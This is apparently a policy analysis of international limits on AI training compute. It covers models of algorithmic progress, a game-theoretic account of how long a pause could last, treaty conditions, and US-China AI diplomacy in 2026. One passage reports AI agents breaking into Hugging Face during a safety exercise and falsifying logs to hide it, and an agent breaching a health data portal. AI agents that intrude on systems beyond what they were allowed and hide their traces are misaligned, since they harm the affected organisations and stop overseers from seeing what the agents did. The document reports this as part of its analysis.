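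### Whether a limit would slow this progress

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold between the two models, and Ho doubts that design changes could explain that much. He thinks better data explains part of it. Another part may be that some improvements save more computation in larger runs, so developers benefit from them only as they scale up.

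In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They removed important techniques from small models to measure how much each had contributed, then added estimates for others from published research. Together these explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seemed to come from techniques that help more at larger scales. The transformer, for example, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3×10^16.

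If this pattern holds for the largest models, a limit on the size of runs would also slow algorithmic progress. The evidence is thin, because the biggest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better data probably explains this, and a limit would do less to slow improvements in data.

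Governments could keep lowering the limit to offset the progress. With a threefold yearly improvement, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7×10^22 after three years. With a 20-fold yearly improvement, it would have to fall to about 10^20, which sixteen unregistered H100s could exceed in under five hours. No inspection system could enforce a limit that low, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

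### Getting more from smaller runs

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did about as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the computation. A treaty can count the computation used in post-training, but some improvements need very little.

A limit on training does not stop users from letting a finished model work for longer on each problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that inspectors might eventually have to monitor how people run models as well. If the dangerous uses needed a great deal of computing power, they would have to take place in large data centres that inspectors were already watching.

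Developers may also become able to divide one training run among many small sites. Sixteen H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the MIRI draft does not require anyone to register them. A hundred such sets working together would need about 18 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. They would cause some, but researchers are working to reduce it, and one team has trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips or the amount of memory allowed at an unmonitored site. Internet companies could also look for the traffic that such a run would produce. These measures would affect many more computer owners than the original limit.

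### Changes that governments could not undo

Peter Barnett of MIRI is more concerned with whether governments could still stop AI development later than with whether they should stop it now. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, identifies 15 developments that would make a halt harder and assesses how easily governments could reverse each one.

| How hard it would be to reverse | Developments |
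|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; a new approach that needs far less computation; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between countries |
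| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitors; the influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

Most of the political obstacles, such as a government's refusal to allow inspections, are reversible. The obstacles that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse are all technical, such as researchers' knowledge of better training methods.

Training a dangerous model would be particularly serious, even if the developer never released it. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The developer could delete it, but other governments could not confirm that no copies remained, so inspectors would have to check how people used even small groups of chips.

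Barnett argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, because researchers cannot yet say how many untracked chips would be too many or predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. He recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also recommends that they develop monitoring technology and share information with rivals.

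This is a strong argument for inexpensive preparation, which would help with licensing as well as a ban. It is a weaker guide to timing, because someone could have said in 2020 that the point of no return might be near and could say it again in 2035. Barnett's measures also have drawbacks. Restricting chip sales, for example, would leave small countries and companies more dependent on a few cloud providers.

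### How quickly a cheating state could catch up

The response window opens when a rival starts to cheat. A state has to discover the breach before the window closes, or it will be too late to respond. Gan argues that this window would shrink during a pause, even if every country kept its models exactly as they were. His model has a leader and a follower. The follower's progress at any moment is

a × e^(γt) × r + δ × (F − F_B).

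Here F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The scale runs from 0, for AI that can do the engineering work of AI research, to 1, for AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The follower does its own research, starting at speed a. Its research speeds up as its computing power grows (e^(γt)) and as its models become more useful to its researchers (r). The follower also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a share δ of the gap each month.

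Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both can be true because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. To fit these figures, diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's progress at first and close 10.6% of the gap each month.

Gan then assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it is training new models. After 24 months of an agreed pause, a follower that started to cheat would have 16 times as much computing power as at the beginning, from more chips or better ones. Its research would speed up by less, because quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. The leader's model would not have changed, but the follower could match it in 5.74 months instead of 12.

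### Why cooperation ends in month 19 of Gan's example

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other side catches it in time, both return to racing and it gets 1.0. If P is the chance of getting caught, the cheat can expect

P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2.

Breaking the limit is no better than cooperating, which yields 2.5, once inspectors have about a 32% chance (P) of finding the breach before the follower draws level. When inspectors have less time, they need more monitoring to keep that chance, which reduces each country's payoff. But neither country will give up more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

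| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | What each country has left (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and at that point the cost of enough inspections to deter cheating reaches 1.5. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

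Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation makes sense |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
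| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research helps an agreement hold by making cooperation safer. Gan assumes that when both sides cooperate, this research cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%. That raises the value of cooperation in the model from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspections.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument and says that no evidence supports particular values. He treats falling behind temporarily as a decisive loss, although in his simulation the original leader would still be the first to reach the top of the scale. He also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal secrets. When he replaces the mild risks in his payoffs with the much higher ones from the AI Futures Project's scenario,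 cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing would be so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused, and its rival would know this and so would not be deterred from cheating.

A 32% chance of detection is also low, because a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If a government would accept only a 10% chance that its rival could cheat successfully, the necessary monitoring in Gan's example would cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause, twice what the whole agreement is worth. His claim that accumulating chips reduce the time to respond is the more dependable part of his argument.

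### Whether Plan A could last five years

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's basic example. Shared safety research would not close the gap. Cheaper monitoring would extend cooperation more than the table suggests, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause. A follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before that pause ended, so the model no longer applies. Solving his equation for a longer pause, with monitoring at half the cost, has cooperation lasting until about month 37. By month 60, the follower would need only about five weeks to catch up.

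A limit would last longer on Plan A's own figures. Forethought expects computing power to grow a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, which means doubling roughly every 13 months instead of every six. At that rate, the limit in Gan's basic example would last a little over three and a half years, or more than five if monitoring cost half as much. The plan's openness about research might make monitoring cheaper, and a switch that disabled a rival's data centres would allow a faster response. But Plan A would pause at a higher level of capability than Gan's example, and it is unclear how much that would change the result.

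A five-year pause therefore seems possible in this model if governments slow the growth of computing power and find cheap ways to inspect it. They could keep the window from shrinking by freezing the number and quality of chips, but companies would then have no new capacity to run existing models. Even then, if researchers found better training methods during the pause, a cheating state could catch up faster with the chips it already had.

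### What would have to happen before states raised the limit?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke looked to eight international agreements for guidance. Four limit nuclear weapons or missile defences: START, the NPT, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The others deal with warships, biological weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None of the eight includes a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their final clauses mainly deal with states that want to leave before then.

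A compute limit also needs a condition for relaxing it, because most of its supporters hope that developers will eventually be able to train larger models safely. Finke compares seven options, including having no condition, and grades them on four standards. A condition is accurate if states can meet it only by dealing with the danger, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether states have met it. The other two standards are how much freedom each state keeps and whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

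| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
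| Conditions that a new organisation specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgments. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by states' freedom, verifiability and precedent.

Finke grades only one condition high for accuracy, which is progress in preparing for advanced AI. This could include a council of experts agreeing that alignment methods work, or a model passing a demanding safety test. An experiment he describes shows how such a test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have raised the limit too early.

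The other conditions for ending the limit also have problems. A database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, so a condition that literally required no incidents might never be met. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. A lack of incidents with small models is weak evidence that larger ones are safe. If states had to create a joint AI project before ending the limit, any country whose participation was essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

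Finke recommends a five-year limit, with the conditions for raising it left until later. A new organisation would spend the five years proposing those conditions, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

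He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave in time to keep up if a country outside the agreement started to build one. He would not include a right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### What the bans on mining, whaling and fishing add

Finke's eight agreements omit the bans on Antarctic mining, commercial whaling and Arctic fishing, which are more relevant to how a limit would end than most of those he chose. The Antarctic ban can be lifted only once binding rules for mining are in force. The whaling ban had a scientific condition that researchers largely met, but governments then insisted on an inspection scheme and never finished it. The same could happen with AI if an organisation sets the conditions later, as Finke proposes. The treaty could reduce this risk by stating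 at the start which subjects the conditions may cover and who can add to them.

These bans also suggest a fifth standard, which is what happens if states cannot agree. The Antarctic ban would continue, whereas Finke's limit would expire unless governments agreed to extend it. A state that wanted to resume training could therefore refuse an extension, and could reject every proposed condition while its companies prepared for the end date.

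Making the limit continue by default would remove that incentive, but would offer less protection than it does in Antarctica. The Antarctic mining ban stays equally strict if nobody changes it, whereas a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models each year as algorithms improve. States that wanted to keep the limit equally strict would have to agree to lower it. A technical body could make small reductions automatically, using a published estimate of algorithmic progress, unless governments voted to stop them. These estimates are so uncertain that governments would probably argue about every reduction.

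Cautious governments will also want a way to leave the agreement, but an easy exit risks letting one impatient member end the pause for everybody. The withdrawal rules could depend on the reason for leaving. A state that had changed its mind could give a year's notice, as in the MIRI draft, while one whose rival had cheated would need to act much sooner.

Finke's four-month notice period would be too long in that second case. If a country could restart only after four months' notice, cooperation in Gan's basic example would stop making sense in about month 4 of the pause. The agreement would need a separate right to resume training as soon as inspectors from several countries confirmed a serious breach. Without that requirement, a government that wanted to leave could accuse its rival of cheating and restart the same day.

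## Whether the United States and China would agree

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a limit on training runs. In 2026 they agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But President Trump has said that the United States will not slow down, and China has not offered to.

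### How AI reached the leaders' agenda

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

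Trump and Xi had agreed in May, before these incidents, to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the time, American officials were especially worried about misuse. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors.

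The summer's incidents added the danger that an AI system might attack a foreign target without being ordered to. A government whose hospitals or power stations were under attack might assume its rival was responsible. Both countries therefore have reason to want a quick way to explain an accident to the other, even if neither wants to limit its own companies.

### What the two governments agreed in September

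Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held a first discussion of AI in New York shortly before Xi's visit. The Chinese commerce ministry described it as part of the existing trade talks, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments published statements on 26 September. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold another dialogue in November, create a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

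The US and Chinese accounts of the AI agreement differed mostly in wording. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI and stressed that AI "must be kept under human control" (War on the Rocks). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

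Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas in the MIRI draft it means systems that could destroy humanity. A promise not to build superintelligence would mean very different things under the two definitions, which could cause trouble if the United States and China ever negotiated a limit.

The governments have published few details of the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist who spoke to VOA, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which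 incidents to share.

Even a good reporting law would depend on how quickly a company understood what had happened. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A warning a week late might still prevent retaliation, but it would do little to stop an attack in progress.

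Trump made clear after the summit that he had not agreed to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said he did not want to share American technology with China because the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half (CBS News). MIRI's researchers put the gap at only about six months.

A bigger American lead would make a pause safer for the United States, because China would need longer to catch up if it cheated, but less attractive to China, which would have to stop while further behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows.

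### Bessent's speech and the new chip restrictions

Bessent described the American position more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, but that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The newspaper reported no commitment from him to slow development.

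Sharing test methods might still help with a later treaty. A conditional pause would require American and Chinese officials to accept each other's findings about a model, which would be easier if they had already compared their tests. But officials could compare tests for years without agreeing on what test result should halt training.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, which they can get by renting computing power in data centres outside China. It also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent was therefore leading the AI talks with China while his department, the Treasury, helped tighten restrictions on it.

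The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is developing its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump's advisers have disagreed about these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured them, as did Jensen Huang, who has since resigned as head of Nvidia, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, but acknowledged that China would make its own if the United States sold it none (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

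The restrictions on chip exports could help a future treaty by giving American officials practice in tracking chips. They could also weaken it if they led China to make all its own advanced chips, because China would then lose less by staying out. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that holding separate talks on chip exports might improve the atmosphere of the AI dialogue. That seems sensible if the dialogue is about setting up a channel for incidents. Negotiators could not leave chips out of talks on a training limit, because verifying the limit depends on knowing where the chips are.

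Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. This would rule out Plan A's suggestion that each country guarantee its compliance by placing new data centres within its rival's reach.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said AI had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful.

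The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted from Xinhua, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

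Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding seems to extend this to other major military actions, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human might study an attack plan for an hour or approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds, and both would count as involvement. The understanding also would not restrict which AI models either country trains. It resembles the rule on lethal force that Muhammad Amir prefers to a pause.

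Trump went further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ). The announcement was a change of tone, since he had just rejected global regulation. He may have been referring to the military understanding, or he may prefer rules that he and Xi control to rules that many countries write.

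The dialogue planned for November was the first chance to make these promises specific. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. There appears to be no public account of whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

### What China has asked for

Chinese officials have focused on who should write the rules for AI. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in a fair system of global governance and was also ready to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)).

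In November, journalists asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. She was objecting to China's exclusion from a supply chain. Her words recall the principle that seabed minerals are the common heritage of mankind, which led to an authority that decides who may mine, but she was not proposing a similar authority over AI training.

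None of these statements accepts or rejects the calls from American AI executives for a slowdown. Other evidence suggests China does not intend to slow down. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and AI is central to it (War on the Rocks). Chinese officials can safely call for global rules while the United States opposes them, because nobody is asking China to accept a specific limit. An American offer to cap training runs would be a much better test of what China wants.

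Still, China has taken some of the dangers seriously for years. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts. Human control and better communication might reduce these dangers, which may be why the two governments found those subjects easiest to agree on.

### Voluntary rules in the United States

Three days after the September statements, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

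Meta and Nvidia could sign it alongside companies whose leaders wanted a slowdown, which suggests it required little that any of them opposed. Outside auditors could eventually supply evidence for a licensing system. For now, a company that ignored its auditor would face no legal penalty, and a Chinese official would have no particular reason to trust the audit.

The American position could change. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, KJZZ reported, though mainly because of noise and environmental damage. Later in November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But she is only one member of Congress, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of senators, which the Convention on the Law of the Sea has never received. A president could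 make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it more easily.

### The United Nations and the Bridgetown summit

Many other governments want common rules. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and its new scientific panel published a preliminary report there (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). When world leaders gathered in New York on 21 September, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI.

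The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. This account of the week comes from Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. He welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to license AI companies and halt work on AI that improves itself.

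The UN and the government of Barbados then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Speaking there on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to create within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times). The summit aimed to identify principles and methods that each country could adapt to its own system, not to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

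Few countries could take part fully in such oversight. A UN official told the summit that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 and plans to recommend that his successor, who will have to pursue the deadline, give AI particular attention. Such a framework could build expertise and agreed terms, but it would not limit large training runs unless the countries where they take place accepted a limit.

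### A first stage of arms control or a replacement for it?

On a hopeful reading, rivals usually begin with easy measures like these. They learn to talk about accidents, then share information, and accept limits once they trust the process. The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty describe a similar gradual route. On a sceptical reading, talks and voluntary promises let both governments appear responsible while avoiding limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

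During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on both kinds of measure, but often at about the same time. This history therefore supports the hopeful reading less than it seems to.

| Year | Measure to prevent misunderstandings | Arms treaty signed the same year |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Partial nuclear test ban |
| 1972 | Agreement on incidents at sea | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
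| 1987 | Nuclear risk reduction centres | Ban on medium-range missiles |

Treaty talks began in 1958 on nuclear tests, in 1969 on missile defences and in 1981 on medium-range missiles, well before the measures in the middle column existed. A separate negotiation about weapons made arms control possible, and the United States and China have no such negotiation about AI training.

Arms control in Europe is a better example of gradual progress. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments began to notify each other of large military exercises, and in 1990 they agreed to limit tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. But that took 15 years and the end of the Cold War, whereas training runs would be more than 3,000 times larger after five years if they kept growing fivefold a year.

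Prospects for arms control in general are also poor. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time in November, but agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks (KJZZ).

So far the evidence fits the sceptical reading better, but the dialogue is only a few months old. Several events would help show which reading is right.

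| Subject | A sign of progress towards limits | A sign that talks are replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The governments also report planned training runs | They report only accidents, or do not use the channel after a serious one |
| Testing | Each side lets the other's experts try out inspections at a data centre | They only exchange descriptions of their methods |
| Military decisions | They publish a text that defines human involvement | The understanding remains unwritten |
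| "Joint guardrails" | They open talks on a limit, with a timetable | They give the existing measures a new name |
| Chips | Access to chips becomes part of a bargain over inspections | Both countries keep chips out of the AI talks |
| United Nations | Both support negotiations on binding rules | Either uses the bilateral talks as a reason to refuse |

Advance notice of large training runs would be the clearest sign that the United States and China were willing to reach an agreement. Governments can warn each other about accidents without revealing their companies' plans, whereas notice of a run would give a rival information it could use to compete. A government that gave notice would show that it valued an agreement enough to accept that risk. Exchanging notices would also give both sides practice in counting FLOP and checking declarations before either had to give up a run.

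The two governments' response to the next serious incident would also help show whether they would reach an agreement. If an AI agent from one country damaged something important in the other, they might use the channel to calm the crisis and then carry on as before, or they might decide that warnings were not enough. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could say what the "joint guardrails" are.
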